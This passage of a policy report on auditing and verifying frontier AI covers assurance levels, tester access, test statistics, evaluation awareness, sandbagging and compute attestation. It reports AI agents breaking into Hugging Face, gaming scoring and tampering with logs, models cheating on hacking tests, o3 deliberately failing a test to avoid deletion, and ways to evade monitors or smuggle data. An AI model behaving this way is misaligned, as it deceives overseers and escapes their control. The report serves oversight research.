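| AAL-1 | The company's statements are largely true | Black-box access to several versions, with filters switched off; some documents and interviews | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Achievable |
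| AAL-2 | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Some access to internals; logs, records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
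| AAL-4 | Nobody has a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice visits | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

After three weeks of testing at AAL-1, an auditor might report no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that the company's test results held up when repeated and that the company followed its release rules for that product. Neither level would expose a secret training run. An AAL-3 audit could rule out undisclosed runs above an agreed size, unless the company had tampered with the monitoring equipment or conspired with others. Only AAL-4 findings should hold up against a company, or a government behind it, that is determined to cheat.

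Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They think that checking an agreement between the United States and China may require AAL-4, which they describe as "treaty-grade". This is awkward for supporters of an inspectorate, because the level that would satisfy a suspicious government is the furthest from existing. The Chinese government would learn little from an AAL-1 report on an American company, because the auditors would be trusting the company's statements.

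At the start of 2026, the best existing work was at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. The METR and Redwood exercise at OpenAI is harder to classify because its access to code and staff was more like AAL-2, but it lasted only three weeks and covered one system.

Brundage and colleagues judge AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 currently infeasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. Auditors who want to rule out a hidden model must account for all of a company's computing, which nobody yet does well. They would need records of each training run that the company could not forge, software that detects changes to a model or its settings, and, for AAL-4, trustworthy reports from the chips. Secure ways of sharing sensitive material also need further development. Anthropic and the UK AI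 Security Institute have tested one system that protects both the model and the tester's questions, but only on small models not in commercial use.

The organisational demands are just as heavy. At AAL-3, several accredited auditors would spend years examining anything they chose at one company, and someone other than the company would pay them. AAL-4 requires independently chosen teams that share no tools or suppliers, so that a weakness in one tool or supplier can't mislead every team. The dates in the table assumed that large investments would begin soon. As of December 2026, companies are still negotiating the terms of pilots lasting from weeks to a few months, so early 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-3.

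The rough cost estimates partly ease the worry that audits would favour large companies. At $5 million a year, the most thorough audit would take 0.05 per cent of a $10 billion budget and 2.5 per cent of a $200 million one. An AAL-1 audit costing $600,000 would take 0.3 per cent of the smaller budget. These figures exclude the cost of any delay to a release, which for a small company might be more than the auditors' fee.

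### What outside testers get

Most outside testers have far less access than these levels describe. In December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most had only the access that any customer has, and a few saw models early. Companies set the terms in private contracts, and their published reports often left out the testers' methods or even their names.

There is no standard length for access before release. The June executive order suggests a maximum of 30 days, which would be long enough only for AAL-1, since AAL-2 takes months.

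Testers may also receive a different version of the model from the one customers will use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it gave outside assessors both early copies of its o3 model and the final candidates for release. Testing early copies gives the company more time to fix problems, but further training can change the model's behaviour, so testers need the final version too. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI let outside teams use their own methods to examine abilities such as hacking, planning laboratory work and evading oversight, and one of those teams, Apollo Research, ran 26 evaluations.

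Government institutes have sometimes had more access. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have found problems before release that developers then fixed. In a few trials, the institutes could also read internal documents and a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

Work in 2026 has examined AI systems used inside companies as well as products awaiting release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents that companies were running internally. The participating companies gave METR access to their best internal models, with unedited chains of thought. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR needed the companies' approval before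 disclosing any non-public information.

In March, METR (2026) described a three-week exercise in which Rein acted as an attacker against some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. He found several new vulnerabilities. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage, but a reader could not have learned of the vulnerabilities from that report.

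OpenAI gave investigators much less time after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a copy of their report. The original plan was two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved too limited. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), wrote that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, the period that OpenAI defined as in scope. If all three investigators worked all six days, they had 18 working days between them:

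1,200 agents ÷ 18 working days ≈ 67 agents per working day

Nobody can read the full records of 67 agents in a day, so the investigators relied on samples and automated searches. According to Greenblatt, they still learned that the agents found a general way to cheat on their test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the results, and tried to tamper with logs. But the investigators could say much less about what happened outside the dates OpenAI had chosen.

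On 16 November OpenAI announced a more ambitious programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations will work inside the company:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards for successful work. It will have copies of the model from different stages, records of what the model did and the logs of the monitors.
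- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than auditing. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the arrangement to contract work.

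OpenAI has promised Apollo the tools and computing power it needs for independent tests. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. The report on the Hugging Face incident handled this well by stating that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text said otherwise.

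On 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman said that OpenAI would bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the four organisations get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". He welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but says that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Apollo said early in December that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

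Voluntary access is a weakness because an auditor can lose it after the company has received credit for granting it. Still, the programme goes well beyond black-box testing. Apollo's six people over four months amount to 24 person-months of work, compared with less than one for the Hugging Face investigation.

### When staff talk to evaluators

Auditors can learn from interviews where to look and which written rules nobody follows, but only if employees feel free to speak. A dispute at OpenAI in October showed how uncertain the rules for such contact can be.

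OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 9 October the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly describe the conduct or the information at issue.

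The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. The three also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made others less willing to disagree openly about safety.

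EconoTimes, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones for inspection. The team found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. OpenAI had not approved Signal for such use, but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company that opens its files to outsiders needs rules about who may share what, and disappearing messages make it hard to check whether anyone broke those rules. But employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with an evaluator may well say less to the next one, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. An auditor would struggle to detect this, because an interview in which nobody mentions a problem looks the same whether or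 not there is one.

The November agreements set out rules for these conversations in advance. Apollo's terms allow it to publish information based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rules protect OpenAI from a careless remark by one engineer and give employees clearer permission to talk, but they also give OpenAI a say over evidence that may count against it. An employee's tip can still help if it leads to a log or document that proves the point, so access to staff is much more useful when auditors can also search the records.

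### Why companies limit access

The main risk for AI companies is leaks. A rival could steal the model's weights, or learn a lot from training methods or even a list of failed experiments. Auditors who work for several developers might also carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, security testers and possible buyers. Auditors could work on the company's premises and computers, under confidentiality agreements, with different people seeing different parts. Stein and colleagues suggest that developers grant access in stages, so that auditors earn trust before they see the most sensitive material.

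*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that a good arrangement must protect the privacy of evaluators as well as model owners. If a developer can see the private test questions, it can train the next model to answer them, which makes the auditor's score much less meaningful. Running the tests on the company's computers protects the company's secrets but exposes the auditor's, so the two sides' demands partly conflict. Technical methods may eventually satisfy both, but they are not yet ready for the largest models.

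Testing models without safeguards can also be dangerous. OpenAI has disclosed that its models, running with reduced safeguards, reached the public internet during outside cybersecurity evaluations, one of them run by the UK AI Security Institute. This is a good reason to require secure test environments, but not to leave all testing to the company, since OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face from its own test environment.

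The law can limit an auditor's access even when a company is willing to grant it. Privacy rules restrict who may see some training data, and export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information. An American auditor can often avoid the export control problem, but an international inspectorate could not, since its staff would have to include foreigners. The states that created it would need to change those rules.

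Companies also want time to act on what auditors find. The priorities and principles that OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible when a report would show attackers how to get past a safeguard. But without a deadline, a company could delay publishing an embarrassing finding until the model was obsolete.

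When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst about the missing evidence and say so in the report, as financial auditors can. They would let an independent body settle disputes over whether the reason was good. The risk of a bad report would give companies a reason to cooperate if customers, insurers or regulators cared about the result. Otherwise, a company could accept the bad report and still refuse access, unless the law required it.

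## What tests can and cannot prove about a model

Even auditors who get all the access they ask for must turn a rule into a test that a model can pass or fail. A rule that a model must not give meaningful help with a biological weapon, for example, cannot be tested as written, because whether help is meaningful depends on who is asking and how far they would have got without the model.

### From a rule to a verdict

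Testing first requires a standard that defines whose progress counts. Anthropic uses two thresholds, according to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the company's decision about one of its models. The lower threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make, obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic already treats several of its models as having that ability. The higher threshold is the ability to replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work.

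The standard then needs a numerical threshold. For example, regulators could recruit 200 people with basic training and ask them to plan a harmless procedure that takes similar skills. Half could use the model and the other half only the internet. The model would fail if it raised the share of workable plans by more than 10 percentage points. The regulators also need tasks that the developer has not seen, and a way to draw out the model's full ability, such as switching off its refusals and giving it good tools. Finally, the rule has to specify what happens after each result, including an unclear one.

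Unclear results would be common. If 20 per cent of the people without the model succeed and 30 per cent of those with it, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) ≈ 6 percentage points

The 95 per cent range runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the trial can't distinguish a harmless model from one that doubles a novice's chances. Narrowing the range to 4 points either side of the estimate would take about nine times as many people. A government therefore has to decide beforehand whether an inconclusive result counts for or against the developer. Several companies faced that choice in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards, according to the latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of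 the evidence written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

Once a developer relies on safeguards, testers have to measure those too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that an attack gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. For biological misuse, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 6.2 per cent in November 2026. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would get through this often:

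1 − (1 − 0.062)^10 ≈ 47 per cent

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that has refused a request nine times may well refuse it again, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may become more likely to succeed. A pass mark therefore has to specify how many attempts it covers and how skilled the attacker is. Getting past a safeguard also doesn't prove that the answer would help a weapon-maker, so the safeguard test can't replace the trial with people.

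Tests for the higher threshold need more work. The reviewers of Anthropic's decision urged the company to develop new tests with outside organisations, run more trials with people, and carry out independent risk assessments.

### Why a pass proves less than a fail

A model that gives one tester a workable recipe has broken the rule. A model that refuses every tester may only have missed the question that would have worked. Statistics can limit how often such failures are likely to happen. If a model fails each trial with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence:

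(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be 0.1 per cent. If the model is used ten million times a day, that could mean up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 30 million trials without a failure. Three thousand trials would be plenty to test a rule against rude answers, but even one failure might be too many if the rule is against helping someone make a pathogen.

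The formula applies only if the trials resemble real use. People who want a weapon choose their questions deliberately and can keep looking for one that works. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which simple rewording of harmful requests got past a model's safety training. They also cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in real use. They warn that a serious risk can remain even when a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its faults, finds nothing, especially if the team had little access or time.

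A fail can also mislead, at least in a test of ability, because a model that finds the answer without doing the work looks more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the UK institute checked for cheating in its hacking tests tried to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's cheating rate at 14.1 per cent.

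AISI reads the transcripts to catch cheating and knows of no successful cheat in its published results. It could not have relied on the models to report their cheating, because they did not consistently admit to it when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often left it out of their written reasoning. A set-up error made one task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's systems. That run does not show whether the model could have solved the task, but it is good evidence that the model does not always respect limits.

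### When the model recognises the test

The formula is also valid only if a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. Models are increasingly able to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Given one random transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 89 per cent of the time. Among the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, the newest in each family did best.

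Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so their result shows whether models can recognise a test, not how often they think about it unprompted. A model that pretended not to know would also score too low. Even so, an international inspector could not avoid test awareness by testing models from another country. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found it in Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that their test awareness rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

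A clean record could be much weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises 80 per cent of them and never fails those. Only 600 of the 3,000 clean trials are then evidence about real use. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, and the number of failures it allows rises to 50,000 a day. If the model recognises every test, the clean trials prove nothing about real use.

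It is less clear whether models do change their behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that Apollo Research's measure of models' awareness of being tested had risen from 1–2 per cent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6 per cent in experimental models. Removing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding it made such behaviour rarer, so an inspector's tests could make a model look safer than it is. But in an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real work, and found that all six did worse in the tests.

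Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying that the task was a test made no significant difference. A correct description of the test's purpose raised a model's success rate substantially, and a wrong one lowered it substantially. A model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that may fit this explanation. In one task that offered an easy way to cheat, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The line revealed both that the task was a test and what it measured, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects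 of the two. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, the newer model's stronger response is a bad sign for tests that worked on older models.

How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how often it detects tests. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The newer model might have detected fewer tests, or it might have detected as many and mentioned them less. High rates are still a useful warning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned the tests so often. An inspectorate would also need the right to report that a test was inconclusive, and its rules would have to stop developers from treating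 that result as a pass.

Training against this behaviour may be hard, because it can emerge without developers encouraging it. According to Li and colleagues, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about tests and how they are scored during training aimed purely at improving its abilities.

Developers can also make tests more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes removing identifying details from past conversations and testing how a new model would respond in them. This should give a good estimate of common faults. It will be much less useful for assessing risks from biological weapons, because few ordinary conversations concern them. To use this method, a foreign inspector would also need access to the company's user data.

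### Failing on purpose

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo in which o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note saying that the developers would delete models with high scores. The model worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing set. The researchers had built the scenario to provoke this, so it shows that o3 could sandbag, but not how often it would. Models may also sandbag selectively. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results in which models showed less ability on tests that appeared to be about safety than on tests that appeared to be about capability.

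In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could identify sandbaggers, models that hide their full ability. One team prepared five models and locked the full ability of two of them behind a password, as Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues had done. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three honest models, so it classified one of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

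The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes also improved the honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

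Removing sandbagging may be enough for an inspector, who needs an accurate score to enforce a ban on a dangerous ability more than an explanation of why the first score was low. The result therefore makes a strong case for letting inspectors train the models they test, but it may not hold for future systems. Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging created with the password method may be easier to undo than a model's own strategy. Both sandbaggers came from one older model, the tests had clear right answers, and there was only one team of auditors, so the results can't be used to calculate a reliable detection rate.

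Under a treaty, a developer, or the government behind it, could train a model to look weak in front of inspectors. This problem would arise even if no model ever sandbagged on its own initiative. The first team in Taylor and colleagues' contest trained models this way, and the auditors could not reliably tell.

### What white-box checks add

Researchers can look for test awareness inside a model rather than rely on the model to mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that every model it studied distinguished internally between tests and real use. In some experiments, changing that internal activity changed how the model behaved. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they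 got it to behave during the test as it did with real users. An auditor who could do this reliably would solve much of the problem of models behaving differently when tested.

Evidence from a model's internals can also help explain a bad action. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely, which the transcript alone might not have shown.

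White-box checks are not yet reliable enough to clear a model. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, detectors trained on models' internal activity correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tasks, but quirks in the honest models set off false alarms, and the auditors struggled to tell which readings to trust. Bengio and colleagues caution that methods for explaining a model's internal workings depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them badly.

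Anthropic reports that in 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, a white-box review connected the model's awareness of the test to a specific choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were 32 to 36 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a regulator could correct for a known bias but can do little with a warning that results may be biased in either direction.

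### Scores that go out of date

A correct score can become wrong even if nobody changes the model's weights. Suppose the limit on a hacking test is 50 per cent and a model scores 45 in March. In June somebody releases better software for running it as an agent, and the same weights now score 58. The testers in March could not have measured the model's full ability with the tools they had.

Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power on each answer, so a model may improve after it has been tested. Test results also depend on the choice of question. In Li and colleagues' study, questions that revealed one model's ability to recognise tests could perform close to chance on another. A treaty that prescribed identical prompts for every model could therefore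 underestimate some models much more than others, even though it would look fair. It would be better to prescribe a minimum effort to draw out each model's abilities, require results to fall below the limit by a set margin, and make certificates expire.

Tests also become less useful over time. When nearly every model gets close to full marks, a benchmark no longer shows which is more capable. Answers can leak too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to a test of finding obscure information on the web had appeared in academic papers, blog posts and software forums. In some cases the model also recognised the test and decrypted its answers. An inspectorate would have to keep its questions private, as Gray Swan does. Governments would then be judging one another's models on questions that the developers had never seen and could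 not easily dispute.

Developers also change models after testing. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. An update that seems cosmetic can therefore make a certificate wrong, and repeating the original tests might not reveal it. A regulator could require a new review after any further training or change to tools or filters, though it would also have to establish that the model it tested is the one in use. Frequent updates would make this expensive, so the regulator would need to exempt some small changes and accept the risk of missing one that mattered.

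### Safety cases

Some researchers would replace the single pass mark with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. MIRI's *Summary* notes that safety cases are commonly required in aviation, oil and gas, and medical devices. A developer might concede that its model could, without safeguards, help a novice make a biological weapon. It would argue that filters block nearly all dangerous requests, that staff ban people who keep trying, and that its security prevents anyone from stealing the weights and running them without filters.

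The safety case states the claims its conclusion depends on, and reviewers need to be able to challenge each of them. Suppose the filters miss 1 dangerous request in 100 and the checks on users' accounts miss 1 in 20. If the failures are independent, 1 dangerous request in 2,000 gets past both. If every request that gets past the filters also gets past the account checks, 1 in 100 does. Reviewers must be able to attack both layers together, because testing each one separately doesn't show which figure is right.

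Reviewers also need to question what the developer left out, such as a type of attacker or a way of using the model. They should be able to see failed tests as well as successful ones, repeat the important ones with their own methods, and ask how the argument would change if the model had recognised that it was being tested. Li and colleagues want every safety case to address that possibility explicitly. The developer should also say in advance what evidence would make it withdraw its safety case. After incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic recently raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", according to the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A reviewer would want to know how many such incidents would raise it to "moderate", and what the company would then have to do.

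Unlike a pass mark, a safety case is written by the developer, who can choose favourable evidence, and two competent reviewers may disagree about whether its argument works. Such a disagreement would be a serious problem if one reviewer came from the United States and the other from China. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case before a dangerous project went ahead. They based their main example on a limit on training compute instead, because AI safety was too poorly understood to say what such a case should contain. They also noted that checking whether a developer follows its safety case may require monitoring every copy of the model in use.

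A workable compromise would be to use pass marks inside a safety case. The developer would have to meet fixed limits on a few agreed tests, then defend the parts of its argument that no test covers.

### Rules with and without a test

Some rules are ready for inspectors to check. Others would leave them with an opinion.

| Rule | What testers can establish now | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
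| The developer must run agreed tests before release and report every result | Whether it did, with access to records and staff | Whether the tests were good enough |
| The model must score below a limit on a named test | The score with stated tools and settings | Whether better tools would raise it, and whether the test measures the danger |
| Safeguards must stop 99 per cent of a fixed set of attacks | The share they stop | How they cope with new attacks |
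| The model must be unable to help a novice make a weapon | That it can help, if a trial shows a clear effect | That it cannot |
| The model must not try to evade oversight | Particular attempts to do so | What it does when it sees no sign of a test |
| The model must remain under human control | No accepted test | What evidence would be enough |

The last rule is the least testable. Inspectors could order a company to shut down a group of agents and time how long it took, or measure how much of the agents' work the company monitors. A model might pass both checks and still later act against its developers in a situation nobody tested. Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. By contrast, makers of equipment in older safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability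 limits.

Even with better tests, governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Developers now make that decision before a release, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to validate it. The guidance that UK AISI and its partner institutes completed in July covers how to run an evaluation, but an inspectorate would also need its member states to agree on what result is safe enough. A state whose leading model had slightly exceeded the proposed limit would have a strong reason to argue for a higher one.

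## Whether declared computing can be checked

A company could pass every test with one model and serve its customers another. Suppose inspectors approve a model in March, and the company reports in September that it used 10,000 chips over the summer to answer questions with that model. The inspectors need to know whether the chips ran the approved model and whether they did anything else. They cannot tell this by looking at the racks, so they will need special tools, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out.

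### Four claims

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into claims that a verifier can check separately. The lead author is the same Baker who studied nuclear inspections, and most of the team worked at RAND. In the example above, the company has complied only if all four of these claims are true:

- The chips did the work that the company declared, using the model it named.
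- That work followed the rules, for instance because the model had passed the required tests.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- The company has no large group of chips that it failed to declare.

A cheat has to get past only one check and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch a false report 90 per cent of the time but extra work on declared chips only 20 per cent of the time, a careful cheat would choose the extra work and face about a 20 per cent chance of being caught. Baker and colleagues add that someone might combine small violations of several claims into a large one.

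Model tests can check the second claim, provided the testers have the right model. Checking the fourth requires a search beyond the declared site. Baker and colleagues describe three technical approaches for the declared site: security features inside the chips, devices that copy network traffic, and physical sensors. They also discuss whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They call each approach a layer because a full version could check all four claims by itself, and several together would make up for one another's faults.

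Baker and colleagues analyse only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. A smaller project might fall within the sensors' margin of error. The MIRI agreement would apply to any cluster above 16 H100s, so checking compliance would require much more precise instruments than most of those they consider.

### A signed report from the chip

The chip itself can report which model it is running, a method that engineers call attestation. It works roughly like this:

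1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, where the operator cannot read it.
2. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot blocks any system software that an agreed authority has not approved.
3. The approved software calculates a hash of the model it loads. A hash is a short code that serves as a fingerprint, because changing even one weight changes the code.
4. The chip signs the hash with its key, and the verifier compares it with the hash of the model that passed the tests.

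If the hash in a chip's report matches the approved hash, that is good evidence that the chip loaded the approved weights. The match does not cover anything the software left out of the hash, such as the filters around the model or the instructions the company adds to each question. It also gives no information about chips that send no report, so the verifier needs a full list of the site's chips and an explanation for each one that does not report.

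The method depends on the key staying secret, since anyone who extracts it can sign false reports that appear to come from the chip. It also depends on trusting the manufacturer. A Chinese inspector would have to believe that Nvidia had not built in a way to forge reports for American companies, and an American inspector would have the same worry about Huawei. Baker and colleagues treat untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security problems of this approach. They say the chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves marks and inspectors examine chips at random.

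Nvidia, Huawei, Google and others have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which combines secure boot with an encrypted area where only agreed programs can run. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that these versions also offer limited protection against physical attacks. The current versions are also impractical for training or running the most powerful models at scale, because the models' weights fill several terabytes of memory.

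Even so, proving which model is running seems the most achievable of these goals, partly because companies have their own reasons to want it. A developer that can trace an answer to a particular set of weights can detect whether an employee has altered the model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that they can be traced like this.

To show that the chips did no other work, they would also have to count their operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that H100 chips already contain counters. Their makers designed them for finding faults, however, and an operator can reach them through the chip's built-in software. One proposal would instead spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, with fewer than 40,000 transistors in each. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the circuits would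 take up little of it:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent

Chips have room for such counters, but no working prototype existed when Ansari wrote in April. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips would have the feature. An agreement that relied on the counters could therefore wait five and a half to eight years.

### Copying the traffic

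A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Unlike new chip features, taps can be installed in existing data centres, as the verification researcher Naci Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*.

Suppose a customer sends a question to the company's chips and gets an answer. The tap copies both, gives the verifier a hash of each, and leaves the originals with the company. Weeks later the verifier picks a hash at random and asks for the data behind it. The company can't substitute a false record, because different data would give a different hash. A trusted computer can then check whether the approved model would have given that answer to that question.

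The tap proves that certain data crossed a certain cable, and whether that is enough depends on where the cable is. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for every link between a data centre and the outside world, fast enough for a typical connection of 100 gigabits a second. The device is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the building unnoticed. It would not directly prevent the work itself, but further taps on the cables between chips could help expose it.

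A company might still hide data inside ordinary answers or in their timing. Suppose it can smuggle out 1,000 bytes a second this way, and that a secretly trained model has a trillion weights of one byte each:

10^12 bytes ÷ 1,000 bytes a second = 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years

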